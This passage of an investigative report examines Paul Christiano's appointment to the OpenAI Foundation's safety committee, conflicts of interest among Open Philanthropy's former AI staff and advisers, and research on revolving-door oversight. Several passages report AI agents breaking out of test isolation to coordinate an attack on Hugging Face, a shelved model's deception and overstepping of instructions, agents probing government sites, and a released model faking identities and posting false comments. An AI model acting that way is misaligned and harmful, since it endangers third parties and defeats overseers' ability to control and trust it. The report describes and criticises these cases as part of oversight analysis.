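OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made it an independent committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the only director who had voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the board; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The company then had to brief the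 committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release.

The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied first. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general listed the commitments she had obtained:

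- The committee belongs to the foundation, not the company.
- It can require safeguards, up to stopping a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend that board's meetings and see what its members see.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore the interests of shareholders.
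- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair, must not sit on the company's board.

Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's work went well beyond existential risk. He said the committee could stop a model that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or a badly designed chatbot that would harm people's mental health.

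Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had held up a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, called this encouraging in its September review but pointed out that outsiders do not know when the delays happened or why.

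The review found more to worry about in an incident that summer. During a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, running code on its servers and copying private code. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test in late June but advised that there was no need to stop it. They had not run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

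It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain doubted that the committee could supervise the company closely. Its members are part-time directors, and there was no public sign that the foundation had hired anyone to help them. Such a committee can reject a release that the company brings to it, but it is much less able to find out about a dangerous test in time to stop it.

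Kolter was also still the only foundation director who did not sit on the company's board, and less than two months remained before the deadline to add another. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that condition, since he attends the company's board only as an observer without a vote. This makes him more independent than most of his fellow directors, who must answer for the performance of the company they are supposed to check. But he can't vote against the company's plans until they come to the foundation or its committee.

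### Two public roles

The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would keep his post at CAISI. There he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from evaluations of any company's models.

The broader recusal is sensible. CAISI tests rivals' models before release, and a director of OpenAI should not be reading about an unreleased model from Anthropic or Google. But the recusal also takes away most of the work he joined the government to do, since the U.S. Department of Commerce hired him in 2024 to design and carry out these tests. He can presumably still advise on standards and safeguards, although rules for the whole industry would affect OpenAI too.

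The recusal covers his conduct as a government adviser. The foundation did not describe a similar rule for his work as a director, for example when the committee discusses CAISI's findings about an OpenAI model. He also cannot forget what he learned about other companies' models before September. Having seen how several companies handle the same danger may make him better at judging OpenAI and is probably part of his appeal to the board, but those companies did not give the government access for OpenAI's benefit.

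Cotra now works at METR. She and two co-authors wrote an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published on August 26 (Patel 2026, *Ajeya Cotra*). Two weeks later her husband joined the committee overseeing OpenAI's own investigation. Nothing suggests that this influenced her findings, and METR is one of very few groups able to do such work. But Anthropic requires that reviewers of its own Risk Reports have no close personal ties to the company, and by that standard Cotra would not count as independent of OpenAI now.

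### Why he joined

On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that people might permanently lose control of AI very soon, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to make that risk acceptable. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He did not want anyone to take his presence as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked people to judge the company by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

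His argument begins with AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate such research within 18 months. Christiano guessed it would take between several months and several years. Once this happens, every improvement in AI training also improves the AI systems looking for the next one. New ideas usually get harder to find, and experiments need scarce computer chips, so progress could slow to a halt. He thought the evidence was very uncertain but saw a real chance that progress would speed up. In that case, six months could bring more progress in methods than the field has made since 2017, when Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thought the result would be superintelligence.

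The other half of the argument is that developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power, resist control and hide what it has done, if those behaviors tend to go with high reward. Researchers had long considered this possible in theory, and Christiano thought recent incidents had shown it was more than theoretical. His concern has changed little since the robot hand that fooled its judges in 2017, but an agent that can break into another company's servers has many more ways to earn a reward dishonestly.

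In a footnote, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described the figures as a way to convey how large he thought the problem was, not as the output of a model.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, asked why someone who believes this would serve on OpenAI's board instead of "ripping the wires out of the walls". Serving is defensible because Christiano holds one of the few positions from which a person can lawfully stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and OpenAI would have gone on building models without him. Ben Hoffman raised a stronger objection in 2017, that a respected safety expert on the board makes the company look safer than it is. Christiano's disclaimer only partly answers that, because the foundation's announcement presents him as proof of stronger governance.

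Karnofsky hoped in 2017 to influence OpenAI through a director who cared about these risks. Toner found in 2023 that the board had little power when the staff refused to accept its decision. Christiano has some advantages over both. He knows the technical work better than they did, and the committee's powers are part of commitments to two attorneys general. The committee can also delay a model without dismissing anyone, and the staff would probably accept a delay far more readily than the loss of their chief executive.

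### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, less than three weeks after Christiano joined, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

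Neither Ray nor Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, mentions the committee, although the timing might suggest that it, or Christiano himself, stopped the model. Jackson calls the move OpenAI's "seemingly unilateral decision", but he was contrasting the company with government regulators, so we can't tell from the phrase who inside OpenAI made it. The company is supposed to brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, so its members may well have seen the results, but that would not show that they demanded the cancellation. The two formal delays in Kolter's testimony came before the cancellation, so they could not have included it.

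OpenAI also paused training of its latest models that month, after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this was the company's second such pause in three months. The pauses suggest that the company had become more cautious, whether or not the committee pressed it to.

Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but that no private company should be the one to make it. He pointed to a British government report, published the day the news broke, about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model had carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, created fake identities and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. The committee had the power to stop that release too. What it knew at the time and whether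 it objected would be better evidence of its vigilance than the shelving of a model that OpenAI's own safety staff had already judged inadequate.

### The call to stop improving algorithms

By November Christiano was more alarmed. He told Patel that AI systems taking over within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that the risk was significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slowed down. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

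The rise from 4% to 10% may be smaller than it looks. Someone who still believed the risk was 4% could truthfully call it closer in proportion to 10% than to 1%, because 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. But Christiano's view had probably changed too. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

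He had given still higher numbers in public lectures in Toronto the week before. He spoke of a "coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and of maybe a 20% chance that problems with misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within a year. The first figure assumes a reckless course that he hopes to prevent, and the second includes people who suffer collateral damage without any takeover. The estimates are roughly consistent with one another, though that doesn't make the guesses behind them more reliable. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence, combined with even odds of losing control of it, gives about 17% for a year in which nobody slows down, and some chance of slowing down brings that closer to 10%.

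He also called on developers to stop improving their training algorithms, the methods that get more ability out of the same chips and data, until their security is much better. "I think they should stop that right now," he told Patel.

The demand follows from a worry about theft. Suppose a company gets close to superintelligence, sees signs that it is losing control, and wants to slow down. If a rival such as China has stolen its model or methods, the company will feel unable to slow down because the rival would go ahead without it. Algorithms are especially easy to lose because a few pages of notes or code may contain the important ideas, and they spread when employees change jobs. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got far enough inside both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their work on algorithms. He expected the necessary repairs to take at least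 months, possibly six to twelve.

Karnofsky started from much the same facts but reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that Anthropic should stop promising a level of protection it could not reach without a pause. Christiano sees the lack of protection as the reason to pause, because competitors will soon benefit from whatever the leaders discover anyway. Christiano's argument is strong if theft is as easy as he says, but weaker for a competitor such as Google, which can develop good algorithms itself and would use the pause to catch up.

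Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not say who supported it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) urged people to hear Christiano out and observed that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described almost the same danger in 2016. Two weeks after the interview, Anthropic postponed its next large training run, partly to protect its models better, but continued its research on algorithms.

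Christiano's own committee may not be able to order what he wants, even at OpenAI. It can require safeguards in model development and stop a release, but a company uses a better training method internally and never releases it. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI has never explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that defines what the committee must approve. Weak protection against theft is plainly a security matter, so the committee could at least insist on repairs. Whether it could make researchers stop work until the repairs were finished depends on a written consent of the foundation's board that OpenAI has not published.

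## The less famous advisers and staff

Karnofsky, Amodei, Toner, Beckstead and Christiano are the best known of the ten people who ran or advised Open Philanthropy's early AI program. They are well known because they reached powerful positions, so their careers can't show how common it was to reach one. Of the other five, Chris Olah and Catherine Olsson went to Anthropic, Jacob Steinhardt became a professor, Luke Muehlhauser still works for the funder, and Daniel Dewey left to work on his own projects with its funding.

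### Advising from inside a lab

Christopher Olah worked at Google Brain when he advised Open Philanthropy in 2016. He later led interpretability research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. On his personal website, he describes his work as "reverse engineering artificial neural networks into human understandable algorithms". If this work succeeds, inspectors could look for dangerous aims inside a model instead of relying on how it behaves in a test.

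Olah still leads this research at Anthropic and has become a billionaire. Fortune (2026) reported that he sat beside Pope Leo XIV at the presentation of the pope's first encyclical, on the dangers of AI. Olah, an atheist, acknowledged that he was an odd choice of speaker. OpenAI is the only one of his three employers with a known Open Philanthropy grant, though Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic themselves.

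Open Philanthropy's advisers commonly worked at labs. When Open Philanthropy published examples of alignment research it found promising, it got some of them from its technical advisers, whom it described as machine learning researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford. In his 2017 talk, Dewey also mentioned advisers at DeepMind. None of the four known advisers worked at DeepMind, so either Dewey was being imprecise or there were others whose names are not public.

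The arrangement gave employees of two leading AI developers a say in which problems academics got money to study. Academics normally publish their work, so anyone could use the results, including the two developers.

### The Distill Prize

A small grant from March 2017 shows how hard these ties are to trace. Olah had co-founded Distill, a journal for explaining machine learning clearly. Dewey investigated a $25,000 grant for a prize connected with the journal, and Open Philanthropy also agreed to administer the prize. According to Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning — General Support*, the other donors to the prize's $125,000 endowment were Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy recommended its $30 million grant to OpenAI in the same month.

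Open Philanthropy estimated a 60% chance that the prize would run just as well without its money, and only a 10% chance that it would not happen at all. The prize appealed to it partly as a way to meet researchers who wrote clearly about how AI systems work, since they might also be willing to think about the risks.

The grant page lists Olah as a donor but does not identify him as Open Philanthropy's adviser or Distill's co-founder. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says the organization generally stopped publishing staff members' ties to grantees in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. The omission therefore proves little, since a note about Olah could have been removed. Investigators must still report their ties internally, and whoever approves a grant must consider those ties first.

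Open Philanthropy wanted to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees. It also argued that refusing to fund anyone its staff knew would rule out some of its best opportunities. The policy is reasonable for a $25,000 prize to which the adviser was giving his own money. But it also covers grants of many millions of dollars, and outsiders can't check how Open Philanthropy handled a tie it never disclosed.

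### Steinhardt's grants

Steinhardt began advising Open Philanthropy while he was Percy Liang's doctoral student at Stanford. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students to work on AI safety. Steinhardt later became a professor at Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records a grant of $1,111,000 over three years for research he led there. The grant let him pay his own students. Dewey, who had worked with Steinhardt on the 2016 review of MIRI, investigated both grants.

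Open Philanthropy also gave $100,000 toward running Steinhardt's lab. In May 2025 it recommended another $2,587,634 for computing power, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. The three grants for his own lab total about $3.8 million. SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography from a Singapore conference on AI, says he was once a research scientist at OpenAI and a fellow at CSET, both of which Open Philanthropy had funded.

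Good Ventures does not mention Steinhardt's advisory role in its listings of the Berkeley grants. It is unclear whether he was an adviser and a grantee at the same time. Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt* calls him a technical adviser to the "Open Philanthropy Project" and also names his latest venture, launched in October 2024. But the outdated name suggests the line about advising is older than the rest.

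Steinhardt had a good case for funding regardless of his ties. He had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and few professors worked on those questions in 2019. In his talk, Dewey had described the program's academic grants as "relationship-based". He thought its research interests were unusual and hard to communicate, so he wanted to spend a lot of time with professors and students before giving them money. Steinhardt was already familiar with those interests. Choosing grantees this way was bound to favor people the program already knew, even if every investigator was scrupulous.

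His new venture is Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for monitoring, testing and interpreting AI agents. It says developers have used these tools to align models such as Claude 4 (Transluce). Transluce's *Our Purpose* names Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures as supporters and does not mention Open Philanthropy, though it does not claim to list every supporter. If Open Philanthropy is not a donor, he is unusual among the early group in building a check on the labs with money from other funders.

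### Leaving the program

Dewey said in 2017 that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure" how to build a field of experts on AI strategy, because no academic discipline already had people with the right skills. He was more confident about technical research, where universities had plenty of able students, and he planned a fellowship for them.

He left in 2021. That May, Open Philanthropy recommended $175,000 for him to summarize alignment research and look into projects that junior researchers could take up. Nick Beckstead, his former manager, investigated the grant. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended another $175,000 for him to continue a website about the global risk from AI and develop proposals for safety experiments. What he did after that is unclear.

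Beckstead knew the quality of Dewey's work better than any outsider could, but he would also have found it harder to turn Dewey down. Open Philanthropy did at least disclose that Dewey was its former program officer. The grant to CSET, where Toner went, was far larger, but she was not the main reason for it.

Levine quotes Olsson as saying that every student she interviewed for Dewey's fellowship had a different view of where AI was going. Olsson was still at Open Philanthropy in July 2020, when her old school's magazine profiled her in *Catherine Olsson ’08* (Collins, 2020). In the profile, Olsson asked readers to imagine companies using AI systems as "virtual staff" and putting them in charge of important business or policy processes.

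She left in 2021, and the evidence for her next job is weaker than for anyone else's. LLMpeople, a directory of people who work on language models, lists her under Anthropic and links to an author page on the company's website. It also credits her on two papers, one about training a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback and one about aligning a model with input from the public. This is good evidence that she worked at Anthropic, but not that she still does. She had already worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before Open Philanthropy, so the move to Anthropic was a return to AI companies.

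### Muehlhauser and Anthropic's board

Muehlhauser is the only one of the ten who stayed. Before joining in 2015, he ran MIRI, which Open Philanthropy soon began to fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, his early research ranged from forecasting to animal consciousness, and he now leads the funder's grantmaking on AI governance and international policy.

Muehlhauser also sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024. Anthropic announced that he was leaving to focus on Open Philanthropy when its Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, to the board. Muehlhauser has said that the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. While he held both positions, he was funding groups that might propose rules for AI companies and had a legal duty to look after one of those companies.

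Some people who follow AI safety thought Muehlhauser had given up the more important job when he left Anthropic's board. They argued that Open Philanthropy could have found another grantmaker with similar views, and that it supported few policies Anthropic opposed. They had a point about the board, since none of the three directors the trust had in place in October 2026 came from AI safety. But Muehlhauser was only one of several directors, and if he had stayed, critics of Open Philanthropy's policy grants would have had a much stronger case.

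In July 2026 he handed over American AI policy to Caleb Watney, whom he had helped recruit. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) describes how Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy supported from early on. Watney moved from a grantee to the funder, the opposite of Toner's move, and will now judge applications from people he used to work with. He brought a different background, having worked at several think tanks focused on innovation and economic policy.

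### A researcher's reasons for joining Anthropic

Open Philanthropy also employed researchers who wrote about AI risk but did not run the grants program. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined full time at the start of 2019 and eventually led the team that examined the beliefs behind its AI spending. He sums up those beliefs in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". His team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow the argument and point out mistakes even if they did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers. This was a serious response to Karnofsky's worry about an echo chamber, although the team expected few people to read its reports that closely.

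Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the document that sets it out. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. His reason was that AI companies can do some useful things that nobody else can, such as showing what careful testing looks like or sharing evidence of danger. He also took seriously the objection that the worst danger comes from AI systems that disobey such documents, in which case improving the text would achieve little.

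He agreed that Anthropic might be absorbing too much of the field's talent. That could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticize the company, and leave AI safety too exposed to the failure of one organization. He went anyway because he thought Anthropic was the best place for the work he wanted to do. Before starting, he got the company to agree that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave. These precautions help protect his independence, but no individual can do much about the concentration of talent.

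### Where the ten went

The table below covers the six staff members who worked on the AI program between 2015 and 2019 and the four technical advisers whom Open Philanthropy named. The middle column counts each person once, by their main job in late 2026. The right-hand column counts every kind of post they have held since they started working for or advising Open Philanthropy, so some people appear several times. CSET counts as a think tank, although it is part of a university.

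| Destination | Main job in late 2026 | Any such post |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab, as an employee | 4 (Amodei, Karnofsky, Olah, Olsson) | 6 (also Christiano, Steinhardt) |
| Board of a frontier lab or its parent charity | 0 | 5 (Amodei, Christiano, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Toner) |
| Think tank or nonprofit | 3 (Beckstead, Christiano, Toner) | 5 (also Karnofsky, Steinhardt) |
| Government | 0 | 1 (Christiano) |
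| University | 1 (Steinhardt) | 1 (Steinhardt) |
| Stayed at the funder | 1 (Muehlhauser) | 1 (Muehlhauser) |
| Unknown | 1 (Dewey) | 1 (Dewey) |

The four now at a lab are all at Anthropic, if Olsson is still there. Six of the ten have had a formal role at the company, counting Muehlhauser's board seat and Christiano's time as a trustee. Only Beckstead and Dewey have no known job or board seat at a frontier lab.

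Three of the famous five have worked at labs, and so have three of the others. Four of the famous five have held board seats, but only one of the others has. Looking only at the famous careers would therefore exaggerate how often the group joined boards, but not how often it took jobs at labs.

The difference between advisers and staff is larger. All four advisers have worked at a frontier lab, compared with two of the six staff members. The advisers were talented machine learning researchers whom the labs would have wanted anyway, and three of them already worked for AI companies while they were advising. Their careers are therefore weak evidence of whether Open Philanthropy sent people to the labs. A better test would compare them with researchers of similar age and ability who had never dealt with Open Philanthropy. The OpenAI board seats are better evidence of its influence, since Karnofsky's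 came with a grant and he recommended Toner as his successor.

The group has only ten people, so a few additions could change the proportions. Any unnamed advisers at DeepMind would raise the share who worked at labs. Including the research staff would add Carlsmith at Anthropic and Ajeya Cotra at METR, as well as less prominent colleagues such as Kathleen Finlinson, who studied how better computer hardware had contributed to progress in AI.

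## What the moves did to the oversight of AI

Six of the ten people who ran or advised Open Philanthropy's early AI program have worked at a frontier lab, and five have sat on the board of a lab or its parent charity. Defenders of these moves say they put people who understood the dangers of AI where companies and governments decided what to do about them. Critics say the moves left too few overseers who did not already know one another and made the group's members prone to the same mistakes. Some add that the moves gave opponents of regulation an easy accusation, which weakened the policies the group wanted.

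### The cases side by side

The table groups the posts by whether Open Philanthropy paid for them. "None known" means that no safeguard against that particular conflict is public.

| Person and later power | Tie to the funder | Conflict | Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open Philanthropy paid** | | | | |
| Karnofsky, OpenAI director, 2017–2021 | Headed it | Engaged to the sister of an OpenAI researcher; she later co-founded a competitor | Disclosure; left the board in 2021 | No known decision that he changed |
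| Matheny, head of CSET, then of RAND | Both received its grants | Trustee of Anthropic while RAND advised the government on AI | RAND reviewed the trusteeship | RAND researchers helped shape Biden's order on AI |
| Toner, CSET founding staff, now its director | Former employee | One donor paid for nearly all the research | CSET names its donors and collects staff disclosures | Officials used the research, by CSET's account |
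| **Open Philanthropy did not pay** | | | | |
| Toner, OpenAI director, 2021–2023 | Karnofsky recommended her | Considered a merger with Anthropic, in which the funder's donors had invested | None known | Voted to dismiss Altman; lost her seat |
| Beckstead, head of the FTX Future Fund | Former program officer | On the board of a charity whose projects the fund supported | Recusal from FTX matters there, after the collapse | The fund failed; some grantees returned money |
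| Muehlhauser, Anthropic director until 2024 | Led its AI policy grants | Loyalty to Anthropic while funding groups that might propose rules for it | Resignation | The board lost a safety specialist |
| Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Former adviser | The funder's donors owned part of a company their grantees studied | The donors moved their shares to an unnamed nonprofit | They no longer profit personally |
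| Karnofsky, Anthropic employee since 2025 | Former head | Married to Anthropic's president | None known | Led the removal of the general promise to pause |
| Christiano, US AISI and CAISI, since 2024 | Former adviser; his wife made its technical grants | Past posts at two companies whose models the institute tested | Left Anthropic's trust first | Tests of both companies' models before release |
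| Christiano, OpenAI Foundation director since 2026 | As above | Knows competitors' secrets from his government work | Recusal at CAISI from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations | Too early to judge |

Open Philanthropy's grants gave it some influence over the recipients, and outsiders can look up the amounts and the reasons for them. It got a board seat at OpenAI, and it planned to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. It had much less influence over the posts it didn't fund. Karnofsky could recommend Toner to OpenAI's directors, but the grant had run out and they were free to ignore him. The commerce secretary appointed Christiano to his government job, and Beckstead's job at the Future Fund depended on a cryptocurrency billionaire.

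Open Philanthropy did not pay for the most powerful posts, so even perfect rules of its own would have left most of these conflicts to others, such as Anthropic's board or the Commerce Department. The resignations and recusals mostly dealt with conflicts between a person's official roles. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board, and Christiano left its trust and now stays out of CAISI's evaluations. Marriages and friendships led to far fewer resignations or recusals. No public rule kept Karnofsky away from Anthropic's safety policy or Toner out of the merger talks. Karnofsky's departure from OpenAI's board is the exception, if his wife's new company was the reason.

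### What Open Philanthropy disclosed

In August 2017, a few months after announcing the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's ties to grantees and reported them internally instead. It also took down most of the old disclosures, keeping a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to follow the basic case for a grant. It may still publish a tie that it thinks other donors would learn from.

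Its main reason was privacy. This is a strong reason when the tie is a romance or a friendship, because a researcher who applies for a grant has not agreed to have their private life published. Critics answer that the public has an interest in very large grants, and that a grant like the one to OpenAI might now be made without any public mention of an engagement or a shared house.

As a compromise, a grant page could state that the investigator has a close personal tie to a senior employee of the grantee without naming either of them. Privacy also does little to justify silence about professional ties. Jacob Steinhardt's role as a technical adviser appears in a published biography, but not in the listings of his Berkeley grants. Removing the old disclosures also means that outsiders can no longer check whether grants to friends turned out worse than grants to strangers.

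Coefficient Giving's internal procedure for handling conflicts of interest is fairly thorough. According to its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, each investigator keeps a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The organization's lawyers review the list and may recommend telling the other people approving the grant, asking for an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and hiding a conflict can count against them at work.

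Recusal is never automatic. The lawyers consider how serious the tie is and whether another suitable reviewer is available, and in AI safety there often wasn't one. When Ajeya Cotra was making the technical safety grants almost alone, an application from ARC, which her husband ran, would have been hard to handle under this procedure.

The rules on board service have become stricter. A 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* had no section on it. Coefficient Giving now generally discourages its staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, because directors owe the organization loyalty and confidentiality. It suggests that staff attend as observers instead. This comes close to rejecting the 2017 agreement with OpenAI, in which Open Philanthropy valued the board seat more than anything its grant would fund.

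The policy's new section would not clearly have covered Muehlhauser's seat at Anthropic, because Anthropic is a company, not a nonprofit. The policy applies to team members, and its public summary contains no rule about the donors' own investments. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic, worth billions of dollars, was larger than any financial interest an investigator was likely to list.

### Expertise in the right places

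The best evidence that the moves helped comes from testing. Christiano's nonprofit tested GPT-4 when hardly anyone outside the labs knew how, and the US government hired him when it wanted to test models too. Karnofsky also says that the responsible scaling policy, an idea he developed with METR, made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak.

The record on boards is worse. Nobody has identified a decision that OpenAI made differently because Karnofsky was a director. Toner understood the risks of AI as well as most people in Washington, but she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. An overseer also needs information and cooperation from the company, and Toner and her colleagues lacked both.

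The group also used its knowledge to make AI more capable. Amodei helped show that larger models would perform better, and Christiano helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT. Both would probably have done this work without advising Open Philanthropy. Still, having safety-minded people in a lab does not by itself make the lab more careful.

Economists have studied a similar question in other industries, where people often move through a "revolving door" between regulators and the companies they regulate. Some of their findings support the idea that industry experience makes a better regulator. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, traced the careers of people who headed 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64% went there afterward. Allowing for differences between agencies and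 between years, they found that agencies under heads with private-sector experience took 53% more enforcement actions and imposed penalties worth nearly six times as much.

Duchin and Wang's result is a correlation, and presidents may choose experienced outsiders for agencies that are about to get tougher anyway. The paper also gives two sizes for its sample, roughly 500 regulators and 1,338. Duchin and Wang also found that these agency heads were more likely to issue complicated rules. Such rules make a former official more valuable to companies that need help following them, so strict enforcement can be consistent with self-interest.

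*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the results fit the idea that lawyers who hoped for private jobs fought harder, because a tough record would show employers their skill. But lawyers based in Washington showed signs of leniency, as did lawyers in cases where the opposing law firm employed more former SEC lawyers.

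That exception is the part most relevant to AI, because an official testing a model may well have former colleagues at the company that built it. Toughness is also harder for outsiders to judge in AI testing. The SEC's lawyers win or lose cases in public, but CAISI tests models by agreement with the companies and has no comparable record.

### Overseers who know one another

The people who funded, governed and tested Anthropic in its early years came from few separate groups. Open Philanthropy's main donor invested in the company, its AI policy grantmaker sat on Anthropic's board, and all five of Anthropic's first trustees had ties to Open Philanthropy. One of those trustees, Christiano, had founded the nonprofit where METR began, and he then joined the government institute that tested Anthropic's model. A mistake in their shared thinking could have gotten past all of these checks.

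Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that METR hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organizations linked to effective altruism. By the article's count, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI, as the article discloses. Transformer published the criticism anyway, but some of the journalism about the network still depends on the network's money.

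Transformer's sources said that people generally handle these tensions in good faith, but research on revolving doors suggests that good faith is not enough. The closest parallel is a study of SEC staff by Matthew Kubic, Sara Toynbee and Rui Silva, described in McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. They collected 14 years of employment records for more than 250 accountants who check companies' financial statements for the SEC, and looked for reviewers whose former accounting firm had audited the company under review. Teams that included such a reviewer flagged errors 16% to 19% of the time, compared with 32% for teams without one.

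The connected reviewers also asked fewer questions and pressed companies less often to amend their statements. Toynbee suspects they did this without realizing it. Each was reviewing a client of a former employer, not the employer itself, so even a fairly distant connection was associated with weaker scrutiny. Managers might have given them companies with fewer errors to find, but that would not easily explain the lower quality of their comments.

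Other studies look at jobs that regulators hope to get. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms in those firms' ZIP codes, where they might have hoped to work. Later patents cited the favored ones 21% to 27% less often, which suggests they were lower quality.

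Tabakovic and Wollmann have good evidence against the possibility that examiners simply liked certain firms and later joined one of them. Examiners were most generous in years when law firms were hiring. Those who later left for such firms also favored firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. The results don't require an explicit deal, because an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

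*Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found evidence of the same incentive across the US government. Federal officials who earn above a limit, $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their old agency about its business for a year after leaving. Records of 22 million employees showed 33 agencies where suspiciously many people earned just under the limit. On average, 49% of the relevant staff there appeared to give up about $6,400 a year to avoid the restriction. These agencies wrote fewer rules and imposed less paperwork. After the SEC lost its exemption from the restriction in 2013, its lawyers above the limit, who now had fewer outside options, brought more enforcement actions.

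Former industry executives may also be more lenient supervisors. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) cites research on European bank supervision before the European Central Bank began supervising the largest banks. The research found that banks held less capital to absorb losses and grew faster where such executives sat on supervisory boards.

These studies cover many routine decisions by people whose main temptation was a better salary. The AI group is tiny, its members made only a few decisions that mattered, and most of them fear the technology. That fear should make them stricter, but it could also make them lenient toward Anthropic if they believe that it is the careful lab and that slowing it down would help worse ones. We cannot tell from the research how strong either effect is, but it gives little reason to assume that friendship has no influence.

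Friendship did not prevent public criticism. Moskovitz, Christiano and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong have all criticized Anthropic. But using formal power is a stronger test of independence than criticizing in public, and there is no publicly known case of a member of the early group using such power to stop a company that another member ran.

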